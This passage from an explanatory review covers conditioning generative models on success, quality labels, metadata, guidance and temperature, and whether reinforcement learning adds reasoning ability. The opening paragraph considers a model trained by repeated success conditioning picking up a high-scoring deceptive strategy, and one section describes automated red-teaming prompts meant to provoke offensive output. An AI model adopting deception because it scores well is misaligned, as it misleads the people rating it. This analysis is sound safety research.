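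Marks's main hope for safety was that new behaviour would become common slowly. If a model discovers a deceptive strategy with a very high score, the strategy is still rare in its training data. The model may need many rounds before it uses the strategy often, and people could give the strategy low scores in the meantime. Marks considered this argument suggestive but listed reasons for doubt. One was that the model's probabilities for deceptive and honest behaviour might be so close that it switches suddenly. A reader of *Safety considerations for online generative modeling* added that imitators behave unpredictably in situations that people avoid. For example, human demonstrators who avoid knocking over a vase never show what to do after moving too close to one. Physical Intelligence's robots had this problem, and practice with corrections reduced it.

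Progress can also stop, because success conditioning never gives probability to an action the current policy doesn't take. A policy that has settled on one adequate strategy will keep repeating it. The online version of the Decision Transformer prevents this by requiring the model's choices to stay somewhat random. Amin and colleagues relied on the randomness already in their model and on human corrections, and said that better exploration could improve the results.

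Developers could also collect a new batch of attempts after every small adjustment to the model. Russo proves that, when the result is either success or failure, each adjustment then points in the same direction as in REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning algorithm that directly increases the expected reward. With frequent enough rounds, conditioning on success therefore becomes an algorithm of this kind. Marks had proposed repeated conditioning as a safer alternative to such algorithms, which he thought would probably ruin the safety advantages of imitating people.

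## Training with quality labels and control tokens

Success conditioning needs a recorded result for every attempt, but most human writing comes without one. Developers can supply one by using a program to score each document or sentence before training. They put a label, called a control token, in front of each one to reflect its score, then train the model on all of the text, good and bad. Someone who wants good work starts the prompt with the best label, and the model continues with the kind of text that usually followed that label in training. The "Advantage: positive" text that Physical Intelligence gave its robots is an example of a control token.

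A control token avoids a weakness of prompts that name an expert, which is that any overconfident writer can claim expertise. A scorer assigns the quality labels in the training data, so bad work gets the top label only if the scorer misjudges it.

### Keeping the poor text

Labeling low-scoring text instead of deleting it can preserve useful information, since text that is poor in one respect can be informative in others. A badly laid out program still contains the names of real library functions, and a rude comment may contain correct facts. If the text is kept with a low label, the model can learn the functions and facts while associating the bad style with the label.

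*Conditional Language Learning with Context* describes a similar effect in fine-tuning. Context placed before the training text can "explain away" some of the text's peculiarities, such as a narrow choice of topics. The model then learns the useful knowledge without the same bias, and it forgets less of what it had learned before.

*Aligning Language Models with Offline Learning from Human Feedback* (Hu, Tao and colleagues, 2023) also found that labelling answers by quality worked better than deleting the low-scoring ones. A reward model scored about 100,000 answers to users' requests, which were used to fine-tune a chatbot with 8 billion parameters. One version of the chatbot trained only on the answers with above-average scores. Another trained on all of them, with each answer's score written into the prompt. Most of those scores were between −2.5 and 2.5, but when the second version was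 tested, its prompts asked for a score of 5. GPT-4 gave the first version an average mark of 6.05 and the second 7.06. Reinforcement learning with PPO reached 7.02 but used about eleven times as much computation.

The evidence that deletion does harm is less clear. GPT-4 rated the chatbot trained on above-average answers below one with only ordinary fine-tuning (6.45), but human judges ranked the chatbot trained on above-average answers higher.

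### Why the label comes first

A language model reads from left to right, so a label at the end of a document would only teach it to predict the score from the text, which is a grader's job. To write a text that deserves the top label, the model would need to know how each next token affects a label that hasn't appeared yet. By Bayes' rule,

p(token | text so far, label) ∝ p(token | text so far) × P(label | text so far, token).

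The last factor is an average over every way the text might continue. With 100 tokens still to write and 50,000 possible tokens at each step, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ continuations. A developer could sample many complete drafts and keep the ones that end with the top label, but this selects among outputs instead of making excellent ones more likely. When the label comes first, the model directly learns the probability of text given the label, so ordinary sampling is enough.

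Some evidence of quality naturally comes after a text, such as a referee's approval at the end of a proof. The method in *Simplifying the Modeling of Arbitrary Conditionals in Natural Language* (Lu, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) lets a model use such evidence by conditioning on a later passage while it writes an earlier one. It copies the known tokens to the front of the sequence and marks each copy with its original position.

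The method works with existing models after some fine-tuning. In one test, up to 60 per cent of a text's tokens were given, scattered through the text. A fine-tuned Qwen3-14B that could see the later given tokens had a perplexity of 5.62 on the remaining tokens, about 15 per cent lower than the 6.64 of one that could see only the earlier tokens. The benefit was much smaller when the model was given the beginning and end of a text and had to fill in the middle (6.26 compared with 6.36). With no tokens given, the model fine-tuned with this method did slightly worse than one with ordinary fine-tuning.

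Lu and colleagues mention reasoning towards a known conclusion as a possible use, but tested only how well the model predicts and fills in ordinary text. Such a model could in principle take a referee's approval and write the proof that precedes it, without a separate label. The approval would still be an observation conditional, so the proof could contain an error the referee missed.

### From control codes to conditional pretraining

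*Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (Gao, Wettig and colleagues, 2025) traces the use of such labels in pretraining to CTRL, a 2019 language model. Its developers began each training document with a "control code", such as the website it came from, and users could choose a code to steer the output. The year prefixes that Dhingra and colleagues tested are the same kind of label, and neither they nor CTRL's codes measure quality.

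In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023), Korbak, Shi and colleagues labeled text that people would not want a model to produce. They pretrained models with 124 million parameters on 3.32 billion tokens for three tasks: avoiding offensive language, avoiding personal information such as phone numbers, and following PEP8, the standard style guide for Python code. An automatic scorer rated each sentence or line of code, and the researchers put a "good" or "bad" token in front of it. Labeling each sentence or line worked much better than giving a whole document one label.

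The researchers compared these models with ordinary pretraining and with four other ways of using the same scores, including deletion. For offensive language, the average probability that a sample was toxic, according to a classifier, fell from 0.0141 with ordinary pretraining to 0.0011 with labels. Labels gave the best overall balance between following the preferences and keeping general ability.

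Keeping poor text with a label doesn't always work better than deleting it. Deletion came first or second at following the preferences, and it was the best method for PEP8. On two of the three tasks, it reduced general ability more than any other method, as measured by how far the model's output diverged from a much larger model's. But when the models had to write working programs and had 100 tries per problem, only deletion matched ordinary pretraining, and the models trained with labels fell behind.

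Labels worked better the earlier they started. Using labels throughout pretraining brought the score for leaking personal information down to 0.0013. Pretraining normally and using the scores only in the second half of training gave a best result of 0.0018, and using them only in the last tenth gave 0.0023.

Korbak and colleagues tested how well the models resisted misuse by having another language model write prompts meant to provoke bad output. They repeated this for ten rounds, building on the most effective prompts. For offensive language and personal information, the models trained with labels stayed ahead of ordinary ones by up to a factor of ten, but their scores were still getting worse in the last round.

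These experiments show how to avoid a fault, which is easier than producing excellence. Most sentences are presumably inoffensive and would qualify for a "good" label of this kind, so conditioning on it can hardly make an excellent output more probable, though it can reduce the probability of an offensive one to zero. The same programs assigned the labels and scored the results, so any mistake they made consistently would have gone unnoticed.

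Such a model learns to predict the labels along with the words, so during sampling it could write a "bad" token partway through a text and continue accordingly. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), a thesis that includes this work, explains that the program prevents this by setting the token's probability to zero. It also conjectures that the models lost some measured ability because the test text had no labels, which made it unlike anything in their training.

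### Web addresses as labels

Later work supports that conjecture. Gao and colleagues began each pretraining document with the address of its website. When used without addresses, a model with 1.6 billion parameters trained only on this labelled text averaged 50.3 per cent on ten tests, while a model with ordinary pretraining averaged 55.7 per cent. Removing the addresses for the last tenth of training raised the labelled model's average to 56.7 per cent. It reached that average with 160 billion tokens, a third fewer than the 240 billion an ordinary model needed.

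Users can also supply a web address themselves. On a test of common-sense questions, the model scored 54.7 per cent with no address, 53.6 per cent with that of 4chan, a message board known for offensive posts, and 60.9 per cent with that of a trivia website. The site doesn't have to exist, and Gao and colleagues made up a suitable address for most of their tests, such as a quiz site for science questions. The average score across all ten tests rose from 56.7 to 57.2 per cent. They chose the addresses without trial and error, so the gain doesn't come from picking the best of many.

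The faster training doesn't depend on what the addresses mean. A model trained with a random string in place of each address did just as well on the tests. Marking which documents belong together was apparently enough. But steering the model with a new address does depend on meaning, because a user can't invent a meaningful random string. Faster training and steering are therefore separate benefits, and only steering is conditioning in the sense of asking the model for better work.

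### When labels fail to help

Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, compared web addresses directly with quality scores. They trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of educational web text. They gave one model each document's full web address, another a score from 0 to 5 for the document's educational value, and a third the document's topic and format. They left a tenth of the text unlabeled so that the models could also work without labels.

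Only the addresses sped up training. On nine tests with five worked examples in each prompt, the model trained with addresses averaged 47.8 per cent, compared with 46.7 for ordinary pretraining, and it needed only 60 billion tokens to match the ordinary model. The model trained with quality scores averaged 46.6 per cent. Asking it for "Quality Score: 5" raised this to 47.0, which is hardly better than using no labels. Giving a model both the address and the quality score was worse than giving it neither.

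Fan and colleagues also failed to reproduce the benefit of removing the addresses at the end of training. They suggest that differences in data, models or tests may be responsible. The size of the benefit Gao and colleagues reported is uncertain because they ran each experiment only once.

The gain from addresses also disappeared when the prompts contained no worked examples. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation based on artificial languages whose rules were known exactly. Each grammar had five levels, with a choice of two sets of rules at each level, giving 32 possible grammars. For some models, half of the training examples had labels that stated some or all of these choices. The researchers then gave each model the beginning of a sentence, without labels, and checked whether it finished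 the sentence grammatically.

| Choices stated by the labels | Correct after 5 tokens | Correct after 10 tokens | Correct after 25 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81% | 83% | 82% |
| Three of five | 7% | 88% | 88% |
| All five | 0% | 74% | 83% |

If j stands for the label, a model without it has to predict the continuation y of a prompt x as

p(y|x) = Σⱼ p(j|x) p(y|x, j).

Training with labels gives the model practice at predicting text once the label is known, but less practice at inferring the label from the prompt. The label is easy to infer from a long prompt, so the model can benefit from its better predictions there, but a short prompt gives it little indication of which grammar it is continuing. The models trained with labels predicted text better whenever they received the label.

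This weakness hardly matters to someone who always supplies the top label. It matters more to a developer who hopes that training with labels will make a model better at recognising skill from an ordinary prompt, because the labels can make it worse at this.

A user can also exaggerate a label. Fan and colleagues multiplied each token's usual probability by

[p(token | label) / p(token | no label)]^γ,

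where the usual probability is the one without the label. With γ = 1 this is ordinary conditioning, and with γ = 1.5 it counts the label's evidence one and a half times. For the model trained with quality scores, this raised GPT-4o's rating of its text on health from 8.20 to 8.69 out of 10. On history, though, an ordinary model given the same words and the same exaggeration scored 7.04, compared with 6.45 for the model trained to use them. Larger values can distort the content. With a label for fashion blogs and γ = 4, a model wrote that Julius Caesar was assassinated because "he wore too much jewelry".

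### Five labels and written critiques

*Introspective X Training* (Cui, Lu and colleagues, 2026), by a group mostly at NVIDIA, reports the most favourable results for quality labels. A language model rated documents for writing style, expertise, educational value, factual accuracy and efficiency. It combined these ratings into one of five labels, from "low" to "high", and wrote a critique of one or two sentences. The researchers put either the label or the critique in front of the document.

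They first trained a model with 7.5 billion parameters from scratch on about 106 billion tokens, labelling only the text about mathematics and code. It averaged 48.7 per cent on eight tests, compared with 43.1 for ordinary training, and most of the gain was in mathematics and programming. In further training on mathematics or code alone, training with labels reached the same accuracy with up to 2.8 times less computation, including the computation used by the judge. Without a label in the prompt, the same models did about as well as ordinary ones, which is good evidence that the label in the prompt produced the improvement.

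A second comparison started from a model that had already been trained on 95 billion tokens. All three versions in the table trained on the same mixed dataset. The ordinary version's prompt could also include a critique, so that the other versions would not have an advantage merely because their prompts were more helpful.

| Version | School maths (GSM8K) | Harder maths (MATH) | Programming (HumanEval) | Average of eight tests |
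|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 29.7% | 48.7% | 46.0% | 49.6% |
| Five labels | 41.2% | 51.6% | 50.5% | 53.1% |
| Written critiques | 59.5% | 46.5% | 54.9% | 55.7% |

Training with critiques beat training with labels by 2.6 points, but the lead shrinks to 0.4 without GSM8K, whose training questions were in the dataset. The remaining lead is small even though a critique can state why a text is good, which ought to give the model more to learn from than a label does.

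The results were less consistent for a larger model already trained on 18 trillion tokens. After further training on code, labels raised its HumanEval score by about 10 points compared with ordinary training, but lowered its score on MBPP, another programming test, by almost 5. Further training on mathematics reduced its GSM8K score from 92.1 per cent to 78.3 per cent without labels and to 87.5 per cent with them.

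Labels raised the averages by only 0.8 to 1.7 points in fine-tuning on example conversations. Cui and colleagues attribute the small gains to the data, which earlier filtering had made so uniform that most examples got similar scores. On one dataset, they had the judge compare examples in pairs instead, which separates them better, and the gain rose from 1.7 to 2.4 points.

The same reasoning may explain why Fan and colleagues saw no benefit from quality scores, since their educational web text had already been selected for quality. They also used a smaller model and a simpler scorer, and labelled text on every subject, whereas the five labels in the table marked only mathematics and code, where good and bad work differ clearly. Cui and colleagues also tried labelling their whole mixed dataset. The average of the eight tests was almost the same (53.2 per cent compared with 53.1), but the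 average without GSM8K was lower when everything was labelled (51.1 per cent compared with 54.7), so labelling every subject may weaken the benefit.

### A broad label and a narrow one

Given the top label, a model produces outputs typical of the documents that received that label. Suppose a perfect scorer ranks a million documents, 100 of which are excellent. Without a label, a model that imitates these documents produces an excellent one once in 10,000 samples.

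If the top label covers the best 10 per cent of documents, it includes 100,000 documents, among them all the excellent ones. A sample with this label is excellent 0.1 per cent of the time, a gain of 10. Half of the labelled documents rank between the 90th and 95th percentiles, so most samples are merely good. If the label covers only the best 0.1 per cent, it includes 1,000 documents, still with all the excellent ones, and a sample is excellent 10 per cent of the time, a gain of 1,000. Both gains equal the ceiling, 1/P(C).

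The model has only 1,000 examples from which to learn the narrow label. At 1,000 tokens each, they make up a million of the billion training tokens. The model can still learn language and most facts from the other documents, which it couldn't do if the developers had deleted them. But it may memorise the thousand labelled documents or learn only their most obvious features, and those documents may include nothing on the user's subject. There is some evidence that rare labels help. When Gao and colleagues kept only the most common web addresses and marked the rest as "unknown", their model did slightly worse. However, a model can probably learn what a small website is like more easily than what separates an excellent paper from a good one.

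Real scorers also make mistakes. Suppose 2,000 of the documents are polished but wrong, and the scorer gives them the same top scores as the 100 excellent ones. The narrow label then goes to a random 1,000 of these 2,100 documents.

| Label | Documents | Excellent | Polished but wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 0.2% |
| Top 10% | 100,000 | 0.1% | 2% |
| Top 0.1% | 1,000 | 4.8% | 95% |

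Each row has 20 wrong documents for every excellent one. Narrowing the label removes the ordinary documents but can't improve that ratio, so a user who asks for the very best then gets a convincing mistake 95 per cent of the time.

The experiments contain milder cases of this. Cui and colleagues' judge applied standards meant for general prose, which are a poor test of whether a program is correct or well designed. In further training on code, critiques based on those standards lowered the MBPP score from 49.6 to 47.5 per cent, which the researchers attribute to the mismatch. The people who ranked the chatbots for Hu and colleagues considered how rich, clear and friendly the answers were, but not whether they were true.

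A fixed set of scores may also become less useful as a model improves. Labels that separate nonsense from competent writing can teach a weak model a lot, but a strong one may need finer distinctions among the best examples. Cui and colleagues scored their data once and suggest rescoring it during training.

### Selection before training

Picking the top 0.1 per cent of documents is about as selective as best-of-n with 1,000 drafts per output. Scoring a million documents in advance takes as many scorings as producing 1,000 outputs with best-of-n, but afterwards each output needs only one draw. If the model learns the label perfectly, labelling therefore takes fewer scorings in total for more than 1,000 outputs.

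Best-of-n scores drafts that answer the user's request, while labelling scores documents that people wrote for other purposes. The model then has to apply what it learned from those documents to a new task. Best-of-n could still select an excellent draft that resembles nothing in the training data, but the top label doesn't make the model particularly likely to write one.

Labelling can require little computation compared with training. Cui and colleagues use a standard estimate that training takes about 6 operations per parameter for each token, and reading takes 2. Their judge uses about 3 billion of its parameters at a time, so it needs about 6 billion operations to read a token, while training the 7.5-billion-parameter model on that token takes 45 billion. Reading the whole dataset would therefore add about 13 per cent to the computation used for training. They labelled about 15 per cent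 of the dataset, which adds 2 per cent, not counting the computation needed to write the critiques.

The scorers were also trained on earlier judgements. Korbak and colleagues' toxicity classifier was trained on nearly two million comments that people had labelled, and Fan and colleagues' quality classifier on 450,000 web pages that a larger language model had rated. Web addresses needed no extra labelling because editors and site owners had already decided which texts to publish together.

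## Asking for better than anything in the training data

Someone who wants a result that nobody has achieved needs a condition that no document in the training data truly satisfies. Such a prompt can fail for two reasons. Even an ideal predictor with unlimited computing power would predict failure if the author described in the prompt would probably fail. A real network also does a fixed amount of calculation for each token, so it may be unable to compute the ideal prediction. A better prompt can change the ideal prediction, but it helps little if the network can't compute it.

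The earlier example of RSA-2048, a number that nobody is known to have factored, shows the difference between the two limits. Suppose a model assigns probability 1 to a page's author having factored the number. The ideal predictor would continue with the right primes, because no others could appear on such a page. A real network would probably continue with two long numbers that look like primes. A prompt with stronger evidence about the author wouldn't help, because the network's prediction about the author would already be right.

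*Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu et al., 2021) gives an idea of the gap between an ideal predictor and a trained model. In a small game used in the paper, the player has to pick up a key in the first of three rooms to score at a door in the last. Random play succeeds 3.1 per cent of the time. If the game has no randomness of its own, an ideal predictor conditioned on success would always succeed, because every recorded success shows moves that work. The model trained on 1,000 random games succeeded 71.8 per cent of the time, and the one trained on 10,000 succeeded 94.6 per cent. Both received the same condition, but the smaller set probably contained only about 31 successes to learn from.

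Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove an upper bound on this gap. In a task of H steps, each worth up to 1 point, the trained model's average score falls short of the ideal conditioned model's by at most

(C/α) H² √(2L).

Here α is the fraction of recorded attempts with the requested score, L is the trained model's average prediction error in nats, and C measures how much more often the ideal model enters some situations than the recorded players did. In a one-step task, C is 1. With an error of 0.00005 nats, the shortfall is then at most 0.02 points if half the attempts got the requested score. If only one in a hundred did, the bound is 1 point, the whole scale. The bound loosens because L is an average over all scores, so a model can be badly wrong about the rarest ones and still have a low average error.

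Even so, generative models sometimes do better than every author they learned from.

### Averaging out errors

The simplest way for a model to outperform the people who wrote its training data is to leave out their mistakes. A sampling program usually has a setting called temperature, written τ, which raises each token's probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results. At τ = 1 the model samples from its original probabilities, and as τ approaches zero it gets closer to always picking the most probable token.

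Suppose chess players in some position find the best move 40 per cent of the time and otherwise make one of six blunders, each 10 per cent of the time. A model that imitates them at τ = 1 also finds the best move 40 per cent of the time. At τ = 0.5 it does so 73 per cent of the time, and near τ = 0 almost always. The effect is like taking a vote among the players. It depends on their errors being different. If they all made the same blunder 60 per cent of the time, the model would almost always make that blunder at low τ.

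Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, tested this with chess models of 50 million parameters. They trained each model on games from the website Lichess between players rated below a certain limit, then had it play 300 games against the program Stockfish to estimate its rating.

| Highest rating in the training games | Model's rating at τ = 0.001 |
|---|---|
| 1000 | About 1450 to 1500 |
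| 1300 | About 1500 |
| 1500 | No higher than its best players |

A player rated 450 points higher than an opponent normally scores more than 90 per cent against them, so the first model was far stronger than anyone whose games it was trained on. It was stronger only at low temperatures. Zhang and colleagues prove that at τ = 1 a model can't beat the best of its experts if each is equally likely to have produced any given example, because its average result is then the average of theirs.

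Most of the improvement came from a few positions. Lowering the temperature raised the first model's estimated chance of winning by 2.15 percentage points per move on average, but by more than 5 points in some positions. This fits the idea that weak players often play reasonably until they make one blunder, and that different players blunder in different ways.

The 1500 model's failure probably has a similar explanation. Zhang and colleagues found that higher-rated groups of players made less varied moves in common positions. They suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random errors, but that a 1500-rated player doesn't resemble a 2000-rated player who makes random errors. They measured variety mainly in openings and endgames, because most middlegame positions occur only once in the data.

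Averaging can make an extremely rare output typical. Suppose a piece of work needs 200 correct steps, and an author gets each one right 90 per cent of the time. The author will get all 200 right about once in 1.4 billion attempts. A model that always takes the most probable step will get them all right every time, without selecting among drafts. So the one-in-a-billion objection is weak for work that is rare only because it is long and people are careless.

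The objection that a model can't do better than its training data remains strong for work that depends on an idea most people miss. If only one author in a thousand would take the crucial step, a majority vote excludes it, and lowering the temperature makes the work less likely. Zhang and colleagues write that the majority-vote effect is no evidence that a model can produce novel solutions beyond a human expert. Naming better authors in the condition can help, since it changes whose choices the model averages, but only if the step is common among those authors.

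### Combining what different authors know

A model can also outperform each author in its training data by drawing on all of them. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, studied this with GPT-2, an early language model, and a network of facts about fictional people and places. They invented experts who each held some true beliefs and some false ones, had each expert write paragraphs, trained the model on the paragraphs, and then tested how many of the true facts it could complete.

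When each of 100 experts knew 20 per cent of the facts and made independent errors, the model answered more than 80 per cent correctly at temperature 0. At temperature 1, its accuracy stayed close to that of the experts.

Real errors are often shared, because people who don't know a subject tend to have the same misconceptions. When they are, a majority vote fails, but the model can still do well if experts write more than other people about what they know, as lawyers do about law. In the mixture of authors described earlier, a legal question makes a lawyer the more probable author, even without a label. Abreu and colleagues prove that, with two experts, the model can beat both only if the one who is better on a given question also tends to be the one who writes about it.

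For research, the most interesting questions are those that none of the training data's authors could answer. Suppose one author knows which town a composer was born in, and another knows which river runs through that town. Neither can name the river in the composer's birthplace, but a model trained on both authors' writing might. Abreu and colleagues argue that this happens when learning the separate facts and a rule for linking them is simpler than memorising every combined answer. They tested questions with two such links and report that varied experts are needed here too, as in the other cases.

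Here the improvement comes from how the network generalises, since the data contain no answers to imitate. The task was also easier because these experts wrote only true facts, whereas people on the web often answer questions beyond their knowledge, and an accurate predictor learns those answers too. Combining two known facts is also much easier than combining, say, methods from two fields that must be adapted to fit together.

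Combination is harder still when a model learns from whole attempts and their final scores, because success conditioning can't in general join the good parts of different attempts. The survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) mentions two later versions of the Decision Transformer designed to deal with this, the Q-learning Decision Transformer and the Elastic Decision Transformer. The first borrows from methods that estimate the value of each action separately.

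### Exaggerating a condition

Guidance makes a model treat a condition as stronger evidence than it is. Ordinary conditioning gives each output x a probability proportional to p(x) p(c|x), where c is the condition. Guidance instead uses

p(x) p(c|x)^w,

with w above 1. Setting w to 3 has the same effect as learning that three independent judges had each given the output the same label. Fan and colleagues' exaggerated quality labels were guidance applied to text, one token at a time.

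In the following invented example, a judge gives a top label to some proofs, and the model knows how often each kind receives it.

| Kind of proof | Base share | Chance of top label | Share at w = 1 | Share at w = 5 | Share at w = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90% | 1% | 29.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Competent | 9.8% | 20% | 64.7% | 3.3% | 0.0% |
| Excellent | 0.1% | 80% | 2.6% | 34.5% | 8.7% |
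| Polished but wrong | 0.1% | 90% | 3.0% | 62.2% | 91.3% |

The label applies to about 3 per cent of proofs, so ordinary conditioning can make excellent ones at most 33 times more probable. Setting w = 5 makes them 345 times more probable, which exceeds the ceiling of 1/P(C) because the model no longer follows Bayes' rule. The matching limit on hidden harm no longer applies either.

Guidance also magnifies the judge's mistakes. The judge rates polished but wrong proofs slightly higher than excellent ones, and raising w turns this small difference into a large one. The share of excellent proofs peaks near w = 5 and then falls. By contrast, in the earlier example with a million documents, narrowing the quality label left the ratio of wrong to excellent documents unchanged.

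The effect requires a condition that comes in degrees. If every output either certainly satisfies the condition or certainly doesn't, p(c|x) is always 1 or 0, and raising it to a power changes nothing.

#### Guidance for robots

*Diffusion Guidance Is a Controllable Policy Improvement Operator* (Frans, Park and colleagues, 2025) uses guidance to improve on recorded behaviour. Guidance comes from diffusion models, which are common in image generation. These models start from random noise and remove it in many small steps. At each step, the network computes one change with the condition and another without it, and the program adds w times the difference between them to the change computed without the condition. A single network can compute both because the developers hide the condition in a tenth of the training examples.

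In the earlier choice between a good and a poor action, conditioning on success raised the good action's probability from 10 to 50 per cent, and a second round with new attempts raised it to 90 per cent. Guidance with w = 2 reaches 90 per cent using only the original record, because it squares each action's success rate, as two rounds do. The two methods differ in longer tasks, because new attempts also show what happens after the behaviour has changed.

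Frans and colleagues proved that, with exact probabilities, guidance of any strength gives a policy at least as good as imitation without a condition. They then trained models on recordings of simulated robots, labelling each action with a situation that the robot later reached, so that a user could enter a desired situation as the goal. Guidance with w = 3 had a higher success rate than ordinary conditioning of the same kind of model on 17 of 24 tasks, a lower one on 3 and the same one on 4. Success rose from 4 to 30 per cent in one large maze, and from 13 to 37 per cent on a task where a robot arm had to move a cube using camera images.

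Many of the other differences were small compared with the variation between training runs. The model solved none of the hardest puzzles with or without guidance, so exaggerating the goal didn't give it a skill it lacked under ordinary conditioning.

The theory doesn't explain all the gains, either. In a second set of experiments, each action was labeled as better than average or not. In theory, w should then have had no effect, but Frans and colleagues found that raising it could still help. This may be partly because a trained network's estimates are rarely exactly 0 or 1. All the tests were in simulation.

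### Requesting a score above every recorded one

A user can ask a model trained with numerical scores for a better output by entering a higher score. If no attempt in the training data has that score, its probability there is zero, and Bayes' rule would require dividing by zero. The output then depends entirely on how the network extends the pattern it learned from lower scores.

Chen and colleagues asked the Decision Transformer for a wide range of scores and found that higher requests generally produced higher scores. In some Atari games, such as Seaquest, they could also usefully ask for more than the best score in the training data, which they took as evidence that the model can sometimes go beyond its data. But its average in the main Seaquest test was only 2.5, on a scale where random play scores 0 and a professional player scores 100, and going beyond weak recorded play is much easier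 than going beyond the best human play.

Hu and colleagues similarly asked their chatbot for outputs with a score of 5, though a few of its training examples may have scored that high.

The recorded scores also have to be higher for attempts that come closer to the desired behavior. In a simulated task built by Brandfonbrener and colleagues, a moving point earns rewards for staying inside a goal area but is penalized in a larger ring around it. The recorded paths were random walks, and those that reached the goal usually spent more time in the ring, so going near the goal tended to lower the total score. Models conditioned on high scores never learned to earn a positive one. When the reward instead increased steadily towards the goal, the same models did well, because even poor attempts contained information about where to go.

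#### The cost of a higher target

*Reward-Directed Conditional Diffusion* (Yuan, Huang and colleagues, 2023) analyses what happens as the target score rises. The method trains a scorer on a few examples that have scores, uses it to score many that don't, and trains a diffusion model on the result. The user then asks for a target score, *a*.

Their theory assumes that the data vary in only d independent directions, although each example contains many more numbers than that. Natural proteins, for instance, are a small part of all possible chains of amino acids, and a chain outside that part will probably not be stable. The gap between the target and the average true score of the outputs is at most the sum of three errors:

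- The scorer may be wrong about outputs unlike the examples it learned from.
- The diffusion model may generate the wrong mixture of realistic outputs.
- Some outputs may be unrealistic, which lowers their true score.

In the simplest version of the theory, the bound on the second error grows in proportion to a when a is below d, and in proportion to a² when a is above d. The bound shrinks only with the sixth root of the number of unscored examples, so halving it takes 64 times as many examples.

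An error that grows with the square of the target eventually outweighs the benefit of a higher target. Suppose the three errors add up to at most 0.01a² for a target score of a. The theory then guarantees an average score of at least a − 0.01a², which reaches its maximum of 25 at a target of 50. Asking for 80 lowers the guarantee to 16, and asking for 100 lowers it to zero.

The experiments followed this pattern. In a simulation with d = 16, the average true score at first rose almost in line with the target, then fell. Yuan and colleagues also used a scorer to steer Stable Diffusion, an image generator, towards what turned out to be colourful natural scenes. Higher targets made the images more colourful but lowered their quality, and the gap between predicted and true scores widened. The predicted score kept rising, so a user who saw only that score would have missed these problems.

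*Unveil Conditional Diffusion Models with Classifier-free Guidance* (2024) proves a similar result without a separate scorer. Its guarantee still depends on how far the requested outputs are from the data, so the problem doesn't come from the scorer alone.

### The dispute over reinforcement learning

Developers train many current language models to reason better by having them attempt problems and rewarding the answers that a program accepts as correct. Researchers disagree about whether this training adds ability or only makes the model more likely to give correct answers it could already produce. If the latter is true, the training is much like conditioning on success.

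The usual test is pass@k, the fraction of problems a model solves in at least one of k tries. Suppose a pretrained model (the "base model") solves each of ten problems 5 per cent of the time. Its pass@1 is 5 per cent and its pass@100 is 99 per cent. If, after further training, it solves eight of the problems 90 per cent of the time and the other two never, its pass@1 rises to 72 per cent but its pass@100 falls to 80 per cent.

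In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue and colleagues (2025) reported that standard training often raised pass@1 but did not increase the range of problems the model could solve with many tries, and sometimes reduced it. This summary of their results comes from *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026).

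A likely reason is that training has nothing to reward if every attempt at a problem fails. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a review of the dispute, cites a proof that no algorithm of this family can make progress if the base model never produces a correct answer.

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) tested a small mathematics model on school problems. It picked out 29 that the base model got wrong at temperature zero and the trained model got right. The base model solved all 29 at least once when sampled 64 times on each. A single sample was right 23.5 per cent of the time on average, so making every answer correct would take only about a fourfold average increase in the probability of a correct answer, or 2 bits. These problems were easy for the model, so the result is weak evidence about problems it solves once in a million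 tries.

The same experiments give some support to the other view. Most of the gain from short training came from answering in the right format, but longer training also modestly improved reasoning. The researchers also found internal features that the model used for arithmetic. Removing them greatly reduced its accuracy, but adding them to the base model recovered only a small part of the gain from training, so the training did more than strengthen those features.

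#### Replies and the meaning of ability

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* accepts that standard training gets stuck on problems with no correct attempts, but argues that training in stages, called a curriculum, can extend what the model can solve. It tests this by checking whether the model can solve a previously unsolved problem with the same large number of tries. ProRL makes similar claims for longer training, and QuestA for modified questions. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025), subtitled "Your Base Model is Smarter Than You Think", takes the opposite side.

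The disagreement is partly about what counts as ability. A language model gives every text a nonzero probability, so with enough tries the base model could in principle produce any proof. A large k can also reward guessing. If the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, 1,000 random guesses have a 63 per cent chance of including it. Results at large k are therefore more convincing when a program checks the whole solution.

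The full title of *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) suggests a position in between, that training adds "A Few Decisions the Base Model Would Not Make". A few decisions can matter a lot. Suppose a solution depends on five choices, and the base model makes each correctly 1 per cent of the time. It finds the solution once in ten billion tries. If training raises the rate for each choice to 90 per cent, the model finds the solution 59 per cent of the time. The base model could already make each choice, but no practical number of samples would have produced all five together.

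In this example, training could succeed only if it rewarded the choices separately or started with problems that need just one or two of them. The review also warns that test problems may have appeared in the pretraining data, which would make a base model seem to reason when it is remembering the answers. It concludes that the answer depends on the base model and on how developers train it.

If training mostly raises the frequency of answers that the base model already gives once in four or once in a hundred tries, a good prompt might achieve much of the same gain without training. If training instead teaches the model to write solutions that the base model would practically never write, a prompt can describe such a solution but probably can't replace the training.

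## Choosing the condition as a form of optimization

Someone has to find a prompt that makes excellent outputs likely. If only a tiny fraction of prompts lead a model to a breakthrough, finding one of them may be as hard as finding the breakthrough itself, in which case conditioning saves no work.

This objection can be made precise. Let P(E|c) be the probability that a text with the opening c goes on to contain a breakthrough, and let p(c) be the probability that the model would write that opening unprompted. The base probability of a breakthrough is the average over all openings,

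P(E) = Σ p(c) P(E|c).

Suppose P(E) is one in a billion. The openings that lead to a breakthrough at least half the time have a total probability of at most two in a billion, because otherwise they alone would push P(E) above one in a billion. Drawing one of them at random from the model would take at least 500 million attempts on average. On this view, anyone who writes such an opening must already have done the search in some other form.

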